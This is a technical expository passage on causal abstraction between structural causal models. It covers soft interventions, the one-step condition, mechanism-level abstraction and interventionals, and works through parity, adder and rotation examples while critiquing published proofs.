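The solutions also agree. If E₁ is 3 and E₂ is 5, the low-level values go from 3, 5 and 15 to 3, 10 and 30, which τ maps to False, True and True. Setting Y₂ to True in the high-level model gives the same three values. This holds in every context, because X₃ = 2E₁E₂ is always even and "Y₁ OR True" is always True. (The calculation printed in Massidda and colleagues has E₁E₂ in place of 2E₁E₂, which would be odd when both inputs are odd.)

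Other changes to X₂ have different counterparts:

| New mechanism for X₂ | Values it can produce | High-level states that remain possible | High-level counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2E₂ | even numbers | Y₂ is True | set Y₂ to True |
| 2E₂ + 1 | odd numbers | Y₂ is False | set Y₂ to False |
| 3E₂ | multiples of 3 | all | do nothing |
| E₂ + 1 | all integers | all | Y₂ = NOT U₂ |

Multiplying by 3 doesn't change whether a number is even or odd, so the high-level model needs no change. Adding 1 turns even numbers odd and odd numbers even, which no hard intervention can reproduce. The only hard intervention with the right restriction set is "do nothing", and it gives the wrong value of Y₂ in every context. The correct counterpart is a soft intervention on the high-level model.

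In low soft abstraction, if the high-level model allows only hard interventions, each restriction set belongs to at most one high-level intervention, so ω is unique. Massidda and colleagues also prove that ω preserves order and maps "do nothing" to "do nothing". If the low-level interventions are hard as well, low soft abstraction reduces to τ-abstraction.

### Two translations that fit equally well

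The last row of the table shows a weakness. "Do nothing" and Y₂ = NOT U₂ have the same soft restriction set, so only their solutions distinguish them. Massidda and colleagues prove that solutions sometimes can't distinguish such interventions.

Suppose that the allowed high-level interventions include two different new mechanisms, g and g′, for the same variable V. Suppose also that

- V(H under g, u) = V(H under g′, u) in every high-level context u, and
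- Image(g) = Image(g′).

Then for every low-level model of which H is a low soft abstraction, more than one ω meets the definition.

The proof swaps two values of ω. Every allowed high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, so ω maps some i to g and some i′ to g′. A second map assigns g′ to i and g to i′ and otherwise agrees with ω. The restriction sets still match because g and g′ have the same image. The solutions still match because V and every variable that depends on it have the same values under both mechanisms in every context. Both conditions in the theorem concern only the high-level model, so a modeller can look for this ambiguity before examining the low-level model.

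Massidda and colleagues' example changes one mechanism in the multiplication model:

| Variable | Low-level mechanism | High-level mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| First | X₁ = E₁ | Y₁ = U₁ |
| Second | X₂ = E₂(X₁ + 1) | Y₂ = U₂ OR NOT Y₁ |
| Third | X₃ = X₁X₂ | Y₃ = Y₁ OR Y₂ |

If X₁ is odd, then X₁ + 1 is even, and so is X₂. So X₁ and X₂ are never both odd, and Y₁ and Y₂ are never both False.

The intervention replaces the product with a sum, X₃ = X₁ + X₂. A sum of two integers is even exactly when both are even or both are odd, so the natural translation is Y₃ = [Y₁ = Y₂]. But the model never produces two odd numbers, so Y₃ = Y₁ AND Y₂ fits just as well. Four contexts cover all the combinations of even and odd inputs:

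| E₁, E₂ | X₁, X₂, X₃ after the change | Is X₃ even? | [Y₁ = Y₂] | Y₁ AND Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | no | False | False |
| 1, 2 | 1, 4, 5 | no | False | False |
| 2, 1 | 2, 3, 5 | no | False | False |
| 2, 2 | 2, 6, 8 | yes | True | True |

The two candidates differ only when Y₁ and Y₂ are both False. In the original multiplication model, this happens when both inputs are 1, and that context shows that equality is the correct candidate. Here no context makes both variables False, so no context distinguishes the candidates.

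Applying the theorem to this example requires a second low-level intervention, so that both candidates have a counterpart. Setting X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ works, since X₃ is then even exactly when X₁ and X₂ are both even. The natural translation of this intervention is Y₃ = Y₁ AND Y₂, but low soft abstraction allows ω to exchange the two translations.

The wrong translation causes errors as soon as someone makes another change. Suppose X₃ is the sum of X₁ and X₂, E₁ is 1, and an experimenter also fixes X₂ to 1. Then X₃ is 2, which is even. With Y₂ set to False, equality correctly gives True for Y₃, but AND gives False.

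### Soft abstraction and the one-step condition

Beckers and Halpern require the models to agree in every context, but this does not remove the ambiguity, because a high-level mechanism can still behave arbitrarily on inputs that no context produces. To remedy this, Massidda and colleagues also require agreement on every state.

Comparing solutions cannot achieve this, because a solution is by definition a state that the model reaches. Massidda and colleagues compare single updates instead. Let F(x, e) be the state obtained by starting from any state x in context e and applying every low-level mechanism once, with each mechanism reading the old values in x. Let G be the same operation for the high-level model, and let Fⁱ and Gʲ be the versions after interventions i and j. Soft abstraction keeps the requirement on restriction sets and replaces the comparison of solutions with the one-step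 condition:

τ(Fⁱ(x, e)) = Gʲ(τ(x), τ(e)), where j = ω(i), for every state x and every context e.

The state x need not satisfy the model's mechanisms. In the ambiguous example, Massidda and colleagues choose the state (1, 1, 1) and the context (1, 1). The model never reaches this state, because X₂ is always even when X₁ is odd. One can still update from it:

| | First variable | Second variable | Third variable |
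|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one update with X₃ = X₁ + X₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The updated state under τ | False | True | True |
| High-level state, τ(1, 1, 1) | False | False | False |
| After one update with Y₃ = [Y₁ = Y₂] | False | True | True |
| After one update with Y₃ = Y₁ AND Y₂ | False | True | False |

The updated value of X₃ is 2, not 3, because its mechanism uses the old value of X₂. Equality gives the correct result for Y₃ but AND does not, so ω can map the intervention only to equality.

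The one-step condition implies the ordinary consistency equation. If x is the solution of the low-level model under i in context e, then updating x leaves it unchanged, so Fⁱ(x, e) = x. The condition then becomes τ(x) = Gʲ(τ(x), τ(e)), which means τ(x) is a solution of the high-level model under j in context τ(e). It is the only solution because the model is acyclic.

It also makes ω unique. Suppose that i could correspond to either j or k. Then Gʲ(τ(x), τ(e)) = τ(Fⁱ(x, e)) = Gᵏ(τ(x), τ(e)) for every x and e. Since τ reaches every high-level state and context, Gʲ and Gᵏ agree on all inputs. The two interventions therefore produce identical mechanisms and differ at most in how they are written.

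The restriction sets alone imply that ω preserves order. If i precedes k, then SoftRst(i) contains SoftRst(k). Applying τ to both sets preserves the containment, and the results are the restriction sets of ω(i) and ω(k), so ω(i) precedes ω(k).

### "Do nothing" needs its own test

Massidda and colleagues state that ω also maps "do nothing" to "do nothing" under soft abstraction, and they refer to the proof for low soft abstraction. That proof relies on the empty intervention being the only hard intervention that allows every state. Soft interventions such as Y₂ = NOT U₂ also allow every state, and the claim can fail.

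For a counterexample, take the original multiplication model and give the high-level model the wrong mechanism Y₂ = NOT U₂. Allow two interventions on each model, and pair them as follows:

| Low-level intervention | High-level intervention | Y₂ after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Y₂ = U₂ | True when E₂ is even |
| X₂ = E₂ + 1 | Do nothing | True when E₂ is odd |

Every condition of soft abstraction holds, because each high-level intervention has a counterpart, all the restriction sets contain every state, and both pairs satisfy the one-step condition. Yet without interventions, the two models give different values for X₂ in every context.

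*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) uses the claim to infer that if two models agree under interventions, they also agree without them. The inference is sound in that setting because the intervention map, as Massidda presents it, relates only hard interventions to each other. When the interventions on the high-level model are soft, one has to compare the models without interventions separately.

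### What to enumerate

When both models have finitely many states, one can check a soft abstraction by going through all of them:

1. Write down the allowed interventions on both models, and confirm that each new mechanism respects the limits on range and parents.
2. Compare the unedited models. For every state x and context e, τ(F(x, e)) should equal G(τ(x), τ(e)).
3. For each low-level intervention i, compute τ(Fⁱ(x, e)) for every x and e, and record the result under the high-level pair (τ(x), τ(e)).
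4. If all results under the same pair agree, they show what the high-level mechanisms must do. Find the allowed intervention that produces those mechanisms and call it ω(i).
5. Check that τ carries SoftRst(i) onto SoftRst(ω(i)).
6. Confirm that every allowed high-level intervention is ω(i) for some i.

Massidda and colleagues also give an explicit formula for ω, which makes it unnecessary to search for candidates in the fourth step.

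The variables in the ambiguous example can take any integer value, but checking one odd and one even value for each is enough, because whether a sum or product is even depends only on whether its inputs are even. The three endogenous and two exogenous variables give 2⁵ = 32 cases. Equality passes in all 32, and AND fails in the eight where X₁ and X₂ are both odd. Comparing solutions checks only the four contexts and finds no failure.

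Sometimes fewer cases need checking. Once the unedited models have passed, an intervention on X₃ requires a new check only of Y₃, and the new mechanism depends only on X₁ and X₂, so four cases remain. If the variables are continuous, checking every state is impossible. Testing a random sample of states can reveal a violation, but ruling out all violations requires an algebraic argument.

Violations take several forms:

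| What the check finds | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One high-level pair has conflicting results | X₃ = X₁/2, rounded down: X₁ = 2 gives 1 and X₁ = 4 gives 2 | No high-level mechanism can match the intervention |
| The results agree, but the high-level mechanism needs a new parent | X₃ = X₁ + 2X₂ becomes X₃ = X₁ + X₂ | The intervention has a counterpart only under a wider definition of soft intervention |
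| The results agree, but the proposed mechanism gives something else | Y₁ AND Y₂ at the state (1, 1, 1) | The proposed translation is wrong |
| The updates match, but the restriction sets do not | The binary adder with X₄ = X₁ AND X₂ | The definition excludes a translation that predicts correctly |

The kind of conflict in the first row is the most serious, because it shows that τ has discarded information that the intervention's effect depends on. In the example, 2 and 4 have the same value in the high-level model because both are even, but halving 2 gives an odd number while halving 4 gives an even one.

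The mismatch in the adder example is more of a technicality. With X₄ = X₁ AND X₂, the two output bits are always equal, and the high-level mechanism becomes Y₃ = 3Y₁Y₂, which can be 0 or 3. But the intervention replaces only X₄'s mechanism, so the soft restriction set leaves X₃ free, and τ maps that set onto states with all four values of Y₃. The mismatch disappears if the intervention is written as replacing both mechanisms, with X₃'s replaced by an identical one. The restriction set then allows only the output pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), which τ maps to 0 and 3. It is therefore worth rewriting an intervention to include the whole group before rejecting an abstraction because of its restriction sets.

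The one-step condition can also be too strict, for example when the high-level model leaves out an intermediate variable. Lorenz and Tull later proposed a related definition, mechanism-level abstraction, which matches each high-level mechanism with a diagram of low-level mechanisms. The diagram may contain several mechanisms in sequence, whereas the one-step condition applies each low-level mechanism only once. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy their definition.

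All these checks compare one model with another, so a model that passes may still misdescribe the world. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case where a soft abstraction turns a valid model of real interventions into an invalid one.

### When comparing solutions is enough

If every allowed high-level intervention is hard, the restriction sets already determine ω, and low soft abstraction is usually the better choice. To check it, one must solve the models in each context for each intervention, but can ignore states that the low-level model never reaches. The low-level interventions may still be soft. For example, doubling X₂ may correspond to setting Y₂ to True.

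Massidda and colleagues state that the two definitions coincide in this case. Their proofs show that every soft abstraction is also a low soft abstraction, but the converse is false. In the ambiguous example without the change to X₃, X₁ and X₂ are never both odd, so the product X₁X₂ is always even. Suppose we replace the high-level mechanism for Y₃ with the constant True. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, the models still agree in every context, so the result is a low soft abstraction. However, it fails the one-step condition at (1, 1, 1), where the low-level update makes X₃ equal to 1, which is odd, while Y₃ is True.

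Whether this failure matters depends on what the high-level model is for. The constant mechanism is safe for predicting the system's undisturbed behaviour. If someone might also set X₁ and X₂, the allowed set should include those interventions. Comparing solutions will then expose the error, because fixing both variables to 1 makes X₃ odd.

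## Calculating the high-level effect of a low-level change

Under soft abstraction, a low-level intervention has at most one high-level counterpart. Massidda and colleagues prove that any counterpart must have a particular form, which one can compute from the low-level model and the state map. One therefore does not have to find it by guessing a new mechanism and checking it against every state.

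### The explicit intervention map

Let Y be a high-level variable and Π(Y) the group of low-level variables aligned with it. For a low-level intervention i, the new mechanism of Y is

g(y, u) = τ_Y(Fⁱ_Π(Y)(τ⁻¹(y), τ⁻¹(u))),

where y and u are the values of the high-level endogenous and exogenous variables. The calculation runs from the inside out:

1. Pick any low-level state and context that τ maps to y and u. There are usually several, and τ⁻¹ stands for an arbitrary choice among them.
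2. Apply the changed low-level mechanisms once, and keep the new values of the variables in Π(Y).
3. Apply τ_Y, the part of the state map that belongs to Y, to those values.

The formula is the one-step condition solved for the unknown. Because that condition holds for every state and context, any pair that τ maps to y and u determines what the high-level mechanism must return. In the published version of the paper, Massidda and colleagues add that g depends only on the parents of Y, so only the parents' values matter in the first step.

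The theorem also shows that a high-level variable Y keeps its old mechanism if an intervention leaves every mechanism in Π(Y) unchanged. The proof assumes that the two unedited models satisfy the one-step condition. The converse does not hold, because an intervention can change mechanisms in Π(Y) without changing Y's mechanism. For example, tripling an integer does not change whether it is even.

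### The faulty adder, line by line

In the binary adder, fixing the sum bit X₄ to 1 changed the high-level output from 0, 1, 1, 2 to 1, 1, 1, 3. The formula gives the mechanism behind those numbers. Start from high-level values y₁ and y₂:

- The state map leaves the input bits unchanged, so x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₂. Pick anything for x₃ and x₄.
- The carry bit still has its old mechanism, so its new value is x₁ AND x₂, which for bits is the product y₁y₂.
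- The sum bit has the constant mechanism, so its new value is 1.
- The state map for the output is 2x₃ + x₄, which gives 2y₁y₂ + 1.

The high-level counterpart of the fault is therefore Y₃ = 2Y₁Y₂ + 1. It agrees with the circuit on all four inputs:

| Y₁, Y₂ | Y₁Y₂ | 2Y₁Y₂ + 1 | Output of the faulty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | binary 01 = 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | binary 01 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | binary 01 = 1 |
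| 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | binary 11 = 3 |

The same steps work for any other change to the output bits. The only extra fact needed is that x₁ XOR x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

| Change to the circuit | New mechanism of Y₃ | Y₃ for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Y₁ + Y₂ | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Fix X₄ to 0 | 2Y₁Y₂ | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| Fix X₃ to 1 | 2 + Y₁ + Y₂ − 2Y₁Y₂ | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Fix X₃ to 0 | Y₁ + Y₂ − 2Y₁Y₂ | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
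| Swap the mechanisms of X₃ and X₄ | 2Y₁ + 2Y₂ − 3Y₁Y₂ | 0, 2, 2, 1 |

When the circuit is unchanged, the formula returns ordinary addition. Massidda and colleagues point out that the formula can therefore also construct the high-level mechanisms from only the circuit and the state map.

### The answer must not depend on the state picked

The first step allows a free choice, so the formula requires every choice to lead to the same result. If the results differ, the intervention has no high-level counterpart. In the adder, every choice leads to the same result because the new values of X₃ and X₄ do not depend on the old ones.

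Adding an alarm to the adder shows how the test can fail. Suppose the alarm X₅ goes off when either output bit is 1, and the high-level model summarises the output bits by how many are 1, τ(x₃, x₄) = x₃ + x₄. This summary works well in the unedited circuit, where the high-level alarm has the mechanism Y₅ = [Y₃ ≥ 1] and output bits with the same sum always give the same alarm value.

Now rewire the alarm so that it responds only to the carry bit. To find the new mechanism at Y₃ = 1, one can pick either of two pairs of output bits:

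| Pick for X₃, X₄ | Number of 1s | Rewired alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | on |

The two picks give different results, so the number of 1s is not enough to predict the rewired alarm. To fix this, the state map has to give (0, 1) and (1, 0) different values. The original map, 2x₃ + x₄, sends them to 1 and 2. With that map, the original alarm is [Y₃ ≥ 1] and the rewired one is [Y₃ ≥ 2].

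The unedited models agreed completely, so checking them alone would not have exposed the problem. A state map that is adequate for one set of mechanisms may be too coarse after a change, so one has to repeat the test for each intervention.

### Failures that come from timing

Picks can conflict even when the state map has lost nothing important. In the next two examples, the high-level model is correct for every intervention it is meant to cover, but the test still fails. Neither example comes from Massidda and colleagues or from another paper, but both are short enough to check by hand.

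An exogenous bit U determines A through the mechanism A = U, and A determines B through B = A. The high-level model merges A and B into one variable Y, which takes the value of B and has the mechanism Y = U. Without interventions, A, B and Y all equal U, so the models agree. They also agree when interventions set both A and B, and set Y to the value chosen for B.

Now take the state in which A and B are both 0, in the context U = 1, and update every variable once:

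| | A | B | Value of Y according to τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-level model after one update | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-level model after two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High-level model after one update | – | – | 1 |

In the first update, B copies the old value of A, which is 0, while the high-level variable reads U directly and becomes 1. The one-step condition therefore fails. The formula also fails, because it gives g = a, where a is an arbitrarily chosen value of A.

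**A dropped mediator.** In the low-level model, X affects Y only through M, with X = E, M = X and Y = M, where E is exogenous. The high-level model omits M and has Y = X. The solved models agree without intervention and under any hard intervention on X, Y or both. But if E = 1 and the starting values are X = 1, M = 0 and Y = 0, one update changes Y to 1 in the high-level model and leaves it at 0 in the low-level model, where Y copies the old value of M.

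In a one-step update, an influence travels along only one arrow. Merging variables or dropping a mediator shortens the path, so the influence arrives earlier in the high-level model. No fixed number of low-level updates per high-level update corrects for this in every part of the model. Two updates work in both examples, but not if X in the second example has an endogenous cause P, with P = E and X = P. Two low-level updates then carry the value of E to X, whereas one high-level update carries it only to P.

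One of the most common reasons to build a high-level model is to leave out intermediate variables. But the resulting model is not a soft abstraction if any omitted variable carries an influence that the model still represents.

### Do soft abstraction and τ-abstraction coincide for hard interventions?

Massidda and colleagues state that soft abstraction and τ-abstraction are equivalent when all allowed interventions are hard. In their appendix, they prove only that soft abstraction implies τ-abstraction and give no argument for the converse.

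The merged chain and the dropped mediator are counterexamples to the missing half. All their interventions are hard and their solved models agree, so both are τ-abstractions, but neither satisfies the one-step condition. The problem remains even when the set of interventions is not artificially small. Suppose the merged variable keeps the pair (A, B) instead of only B, with the mechanism Y = (U, U). No information is lost, every hard intervention on Y has a low-level counterpart, and the solved models agree wherever ω is defined, so this is a strong τ-abstraction. However, one update from A = B = 0 and U = 1 gives (1, 0) in the low-level model and (1, 1) in the high-level model.

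For models built from an alignment, the missing half does hold under an additional assumption with two parts:

- No variable in a group is a parent of another variable in the same group.
- For every group, the modeller may extend any allowed intervention by fixing all the low-level variables outside that group, including those the high-level model ignores, to any values.

To see why this is enough, take any state and any group, and fix every variable outside the group at its value in that state. Solving the low-level model then gives the group the same values as a single update, because no variable in the group depends on another. The corresponding high-level intervention fixes every variable except the one aligned with the group, so solving the high-level model also gives the same result as updating it once. The solved models agree by assumption, so the one-step condition holds for this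 group and, by the same argument, for every other group.

The adder satisfies both parts with its 45 allowed interventions. The merged chain violates the first part, since A is a parent of B. The dropped mediator violates the second. Adding the required interventions would not make the abstraction work, because setting X to 1 and M to 0 makes Y equal 0 in the low-level model, while the corresponding high-level intervention, setting X to 1, makes Y equal 1.

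Massidda and colleagues suggest that the formula lets researchers test τ-abstraction from the state map alone, without searching for ω, and that it might help them learn high-level models by solving a single optimisation problem. Passing the one-step test is good evidence of a τ-abstraction, but a valid abstraction can also fail it. A learning algorithm that penalised every violation would therefore penalise the merged chain and the dropped mediator, although both predict correctly. Before rejecting a model, one should look at the low-level states that produced the conflict. If they differ only in variables that would have settled to the same values once the parents were held fixed, the conflict comes from timing.

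### Matching a mechanism with a diagram

The mechanism-level abstraction of Lorenz and Tull avoids the timing problem because one high-level mechanism can correspond to a whole diagram of low-level ones. Their framework uses category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. They draw each mechanism as a box, with wires for its inputs and output, and connect boxes by joining their wires. An influence passes through the whole low-level diagram before the result is compared with the high-level model.

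They first describe abstraction in terms of queries, or questions one can put to a model. For example, "How does the result depend on the votes in the first group?" is a query that leaves the votes unspecified. A downward abstraction maps each high-level query to a low-level one. In the election with 99 voters, it maps "set the first subtotal" to "set all 33 votes in the first group". An upward abstraction maps low-level queries to high-level ones, usually with particular values. For example, it maps each way of choosing 20 supporters in the first group to "set the first subtotal to 20". The intervention map ω is an upward map.

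In both cases, each pair of queries must satisfy the consistency condition. In a downward abstraction, this makes the state maps a natural transformation, which is a family of maps compatible with every process in question. Lorenz and Tull consider downward abstraction more fundamental, even though earlier work on causal abstraction uses the upward form. In downward form, for example, constructive abstraction becomes a single condition for each set of high-level variables, and the conditions for particular values follow from it. They also show that abstractions of either kind can be chained, so a modeller can go from a detailed model to a coarse one in stages.

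Mechanism-level abstraction applies the same idea to the parts of a model. For each high-level variable Y with mechanism c, there must be a diagram D of low-level mechanisms whose inputs are the groups aligned with Y's parents and whose output is Y's own group. The consistency equation is

τ_Y(D(p)) = c(τ(p)) for all low-level values p of the parents' groups.

If the mechanisms are random, the two sides are probability distributions. Replacing each high-level mechanism with its diagram must also reproduce the low-level model, including under interventions on whole groups.

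In the merged chain, D consists of the mechanism of A followed by that of B. D takes u to the pair (u, u), and τ maps this pair to u, which agrees with the high-level mechanism. In the dropped-mediator case, D consists of the mechanism of M followed by that of Y, and it takes x to x. Both cases are therefore valid under mechanism-level abstraction.

Englberger and Dhami independently developed a closely related definition in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), which also treats abstractions as natural transformations. Lorenz and Tull say that this definition needs a correction, and that the corrected version corresponds to mechanism-level constructive abstraction. Their later framework adds queries, which can be used to distinguish ordinary constructive abstraction from the stronger mechanism-level kind.

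### Which partitions allow it

Whether a constructive abstraction extends to the level of mechanisms depends only on the arrows of the two models and on how the alignment groups the variables. For each high-level variable Y, Lorenz and Tull collect the low-level variables from which a directed path leads to Y's group without passing through the groups of Y's parents. This set, α(Y), includes the group itself. It contains the variables whose mechanisms the diagram for Y has to include. They then define three properties:

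- The partition is simple if α(Y) contains no member of another high-level variable's group.
- It is extra-simple if α(Y) and α(Z) never overlap for different variables Y and Z.
- It is full if every low-level variable in the group of a parent of Y has a directed path to Y's group. Parents that are inputs to the whole model are exempt.

Their theorem states that, under mild conditions on inputs and outputs and with all mechanisms treated as deterministic, a constructive abstraction is mechanism-level exactly when its partition is simple. If mechanisms may be random, the partition must be extra-simple. A still stricter treatment, which does not allow deleting a mechanism whose output is unused, requires the partition to be both extra-simple and full.

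The merged chain has α(Y) = {A, B} and the dropped mediator has α(Y) = {M, Y}. Neither set overlaps with the set for any other high-level variable, so both partitions are extra-simple. Lorenz and Tull show that the election's partition is extra-simple too.

One of their examples, in which the partition is simple but not extra-simple, shows why randomness matters. A variable W affects Z, which affects both X and Y, and the high-level model drops Z. The mechanism of Z then has to appear once in the diagram for X and once in the diagram for Y. If the mechanism is deterministic, the two copies always produce the same value, so the duplication does no harm. If it involves a coin toss, the two copies could produce different values, whereas in the low-level model X and Y always respond to the same toss.

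Mechanism-level abstraction is also sometimes too strict. In the earlier example, the low-level variables are integers with X₃ = X₁ + 2X₂, each high-level variable records whether the corresponding integer is even, and the high-level mechanism is Y₃ = Y₁. The one-step condition holds, but X₂ has an arrow to X₃ while Y₂ is not a parent of Y₃, so α(Y₃) contains X₂ and the partition is not simple. A diagram that takes only X₁ as input cannot produce X₃. Adding an arrow from Y₂ to Y₃ that has no effect avoids this problem, but the high-level graph then suggests a dependence that does not exist.

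| Case | Solved models agree | One-step condition | Mechanism-level abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder, setting whole groups | yes | holds | yes |
| Merged chain | yes | fails | yes |
| Dropped mediator | yes | fails | yes |
| Dropped mediator with two effects | yes | fails | only if mechanisms are treated as deterministic |
| X₃ = X₁ + 2X₂, even or odd | yes | holds | no, unless one adds an idle arrow |

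Neither condition implies the other. The one-step condition is sensitive to how many steps an influence takes, while mechanism-level abstraction is sensitive to arrows whose effects the state map hides.

### Running the diagram after a change

The diagrams also suggest a version of the explicit map that works with merged chains and dropped mediators. One holds the groups of Y's parents at low-level values that τ maps to the chosen high-level values, runs the whole changed diagram for Y rather than updating the low-level model once, and applies τ_Y. The result must again be the same for every such choice of low-level values. This procedure is an inference from Lorenz and Tull's equation, and their paper does not present it as a formula for soft interventions. It is sound for deterministic models with a simple partition, because other groups can then influence Y's group only through the parents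 held fixed.

In the merged chain, suppose B's mechanism changes from A to NOT A. Holding U at u makes A equal u and B equal NOT u, so the new high-level mechanism is Y = NOT U. Massidda and colleagues' formula would give NOT a, which depends on the value picked for A.

The dropped mediator shows a larger difference:

| Change to M | What the restriction-set rule gives | What running the diagram gives | Y in the low-level model when X = 1 |
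|---|---|---|---|
| Fix M to 0 | do nothing, so Y = X | set Y to 0 | 0 |
| Replace M's mechanism by NOT X | do nothing, so Y = X, if only hard high-level interventions are allowed | Y = NOT X | 0 |

M belongs to no group, so by Massidda and colleagues' theorem, a change to M would have no effect on the high-level model. This is consistent in their setting because the one-step condition already excludes any mediator that matters. But the exclusion is inconvenient for an engineer who has simplified a model and later replaces one of the omitted components. In that case, the diagram gives the right answer.

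Under the extra-simple condition, the sets α(Y) do not overlap, so each low-level mechanism appears in the diagram of at most one high-level variable, and changing it changes at most one high-level mechanism. If the sets overlap, a single low-level change can require several high-level changes. In the example where Z affects both X and Y, changing Z's mechanism changes the high-level mechanisms of both X and Y, so updating only one of them would lead to incorrect predictions about the other.

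## Intervening on a quantity spread over several variables

The formula in the previous section gives the high-level counterpart of a change to the low-level model. An experimenter often needs the reverse, a low-level operation that sets one high-level quantity without changing the others. This is easy if some variable affects only that quantity, as velocity does in the energy example. Often no such variable exists, because each low-level variable contributes to several quantities.

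### A rotation by 20 degrees

Geiger and colleagues give a small model of this kind. Two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂, determine two real-valued variables, Y₁ and Y₂, which determine an output Z:

- Y₁ = 0.940X₁ + 0.342X₂
- Y₂ = −0.342X₁ + 0.940X₂
- Z = 1 if 1.282Y₁ + 0.598Y₂ = 2, and Z = 0 otherwise

The numbers 0.940 and 0.342 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so Y₁ and Y₂ are the coordinates of the point (X₁, X₂) in axes tilted by 20°. Rotating back recovers the two encoded quantities:

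- Q₁ = 0.940Y₁ − 0.342Y₂
- Q₂ = 0.342Y₁ + 0.940Y₂

Without interventions, Q₁ equals X₁ and Q₂ equals X₂. The sum inside Z's mechanism is Q₁ + Q₂, so Z computes X₁ AND X₂.

For the input (0, 1), the encoding is (0.342, 0.940). Suppose we want to set Q₁ to 1 and keep Q₂ at 1. The encoding of (1, 1) is (1.282, 0.598), so we have to raise Y₁ and lower Y₂. If we fix only Y₁ at 1.282, Y₂ stays at 0.940, and the pair decodes to about (0.883, 1.321), so Q₁ is below 1 and Q₂ is above 1.

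| Input | Y₁, Y₂ normally | Y₁, Y₂ with Q₁ set to 1 | Z normally | Z with Q₁ set to 1 | Z with only Y₁ fixed at 1.282 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.940, −0.342 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.342, 0.940 | 1.282, 0.598 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.940, −0.342 | 0.940, −0.342 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.282, 0.598 | 1.282, 0.598 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the same as the column for no intervention. Someone who ran only that experiment would wrongly conclude that Q₁ has no effect on the output. Z tests for exact equality, so even a small disturbance switches it off. Other constants can be misleading in a different way. Fixing Y₁ at 1.122 gives the correct output for the input (0, 1), but the quantities are then 0.733 and 1.267, and the output for (1, 1) is incorrectly 0.

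In the plane with Y₁ on the horizontal axis and Y₂ on the vertical axis, the states in which Q₁ is 1 form a line tilted 20° from the vertical. A hard intervention on Y₁ confines the state to a vertical line, one on Y₂ confines it to a horizontal line, and one on both confines it to a point. None of these is the tilted line, so no hard intervention fixes Q₁ and leaves Q₂ free.

Geiger and colleagues say that soft interventions cannot isolate such quantities either, because they too replace whole mechanisms. This needs some qualification. On the unedited model, a soft intervention can do the job:

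- Y₁ = 0.940 + 0.342X₂
- Y₂ = −0.342 + 0.940X₂

These mechanisms make Q₁ equal 1 and Q₂ equal X₂. If an earlier intervention set Q₂ to 0 and the input is (0, 1), Q₂ goes back to 1, because the new mechanisms compute it from X₂. In the opposite order, a soft intervention that sets Q₂ to 0 makes Q₁ equal X₁ again. The later intervention erases the earlier one because each has to replace the mechanisms of both Y₁ and Y₂. A soft intervention can therefore produce the right model when applied alone, but it cannot serve as a general operation for setting Q₁.

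### Changing coordinates and changing back

An interventional avoids this by using the mechanisms already in place. Let F₁ and F₂ be the values that the current mechanisms of Y₁ and Y₂ produce. To set Q₁ to q, one decodes Q₂ from F₁ and F₂, puts q in the place of Q₁, and encodes the result:

- Q₂ = 0.342F₁ + 0.940F₂
- new Y₁ = 0.940q + 0.342Q₂
- new Y₂ = −0.342q + 0.940Q₂

With q = 1 and the input (0, 1), this gives (1.282, 0.598). If an earlier intervention set Q₂ to 0, decoding gives 0 and the result is (0.940, −0.342), which keeps both changes. The calculation needs only the values that Y₁ and Y₂ would have had without this intervention, whereas the soft version has to reproduce the dependence on X₂, which could be laborious in a model with many steps between the inputs and Y.

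Geiger and colleagues obtain such interventionals from a general construction, bijective translation. It starts with a state map τ that pairs the full states of a model one to one with the full states of another set of variables, so no information is lost. Let F be the function that updates every variable once. The translated model updates its own states v* by

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*))).

To translate a model into new variables, one converts the state to the old variables, applies the old mechanisms and converts the result back. For the rotation, the translated model has the mechanisms Q₁ = X₁ and Q₂ = X₂, and Z is 1 when Q₁ + Q₂ = 2.

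Now take a hard intervention i on the translated model, and let S be the operation that overwrites the chosen variables with the chosen constants. Its counterpart on the original model is the interventional that replaces F with

F′(v) = τ⁻¹(S(τ(F(v)))).

This is the recipe used above for Q₁. The result is always an exact transformation, and the proof takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose v is a solution of the original model after the interventional. Then updating leaves v unchanged, so v = τ⁻¹(S(τ(F(v)))).
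2. Applying τ to both sides gives τ(v) = S(τ(F(v))).
3. By the definition of F*, τ(F(v)) equals F*(τ(v)), so τ(v) = S(F*(τ(v))).
4. This equation says that τ(v) is a solution of the translated model under i.

Every step can be reversed, so τ matches the two sets of solutions exactly. The argument also covers cyclic models and models with several solutions or none.

Translating in the other direction can also turn hard interventions into more complicated operations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) replaces two bits X₁ and X₂ with Y₁ = X₁ XOR X₂ and Y₂ = X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 makes X₁ XOR X₂ equal to X₂, so in the new variables the intervention copies Y₂ into Y₁. Whether an intervention is hard therefore depends on the variables used to describe the system.

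The choice of variables also determines what an intervention holds fixed, so "set Q₁ to 1" is incomplete until one names the other coordinates. In the rotation example, one could describe the same states by Q₁ and Y₂ instead of Q₁ and Q₂. Setting Q₁ to 1 for the input (0, 1) would then hold Y₂ at 0.940, which requires Y₁ to be 1.406. Q₂ would change from 1 to 1.364, and the output would stay 0.

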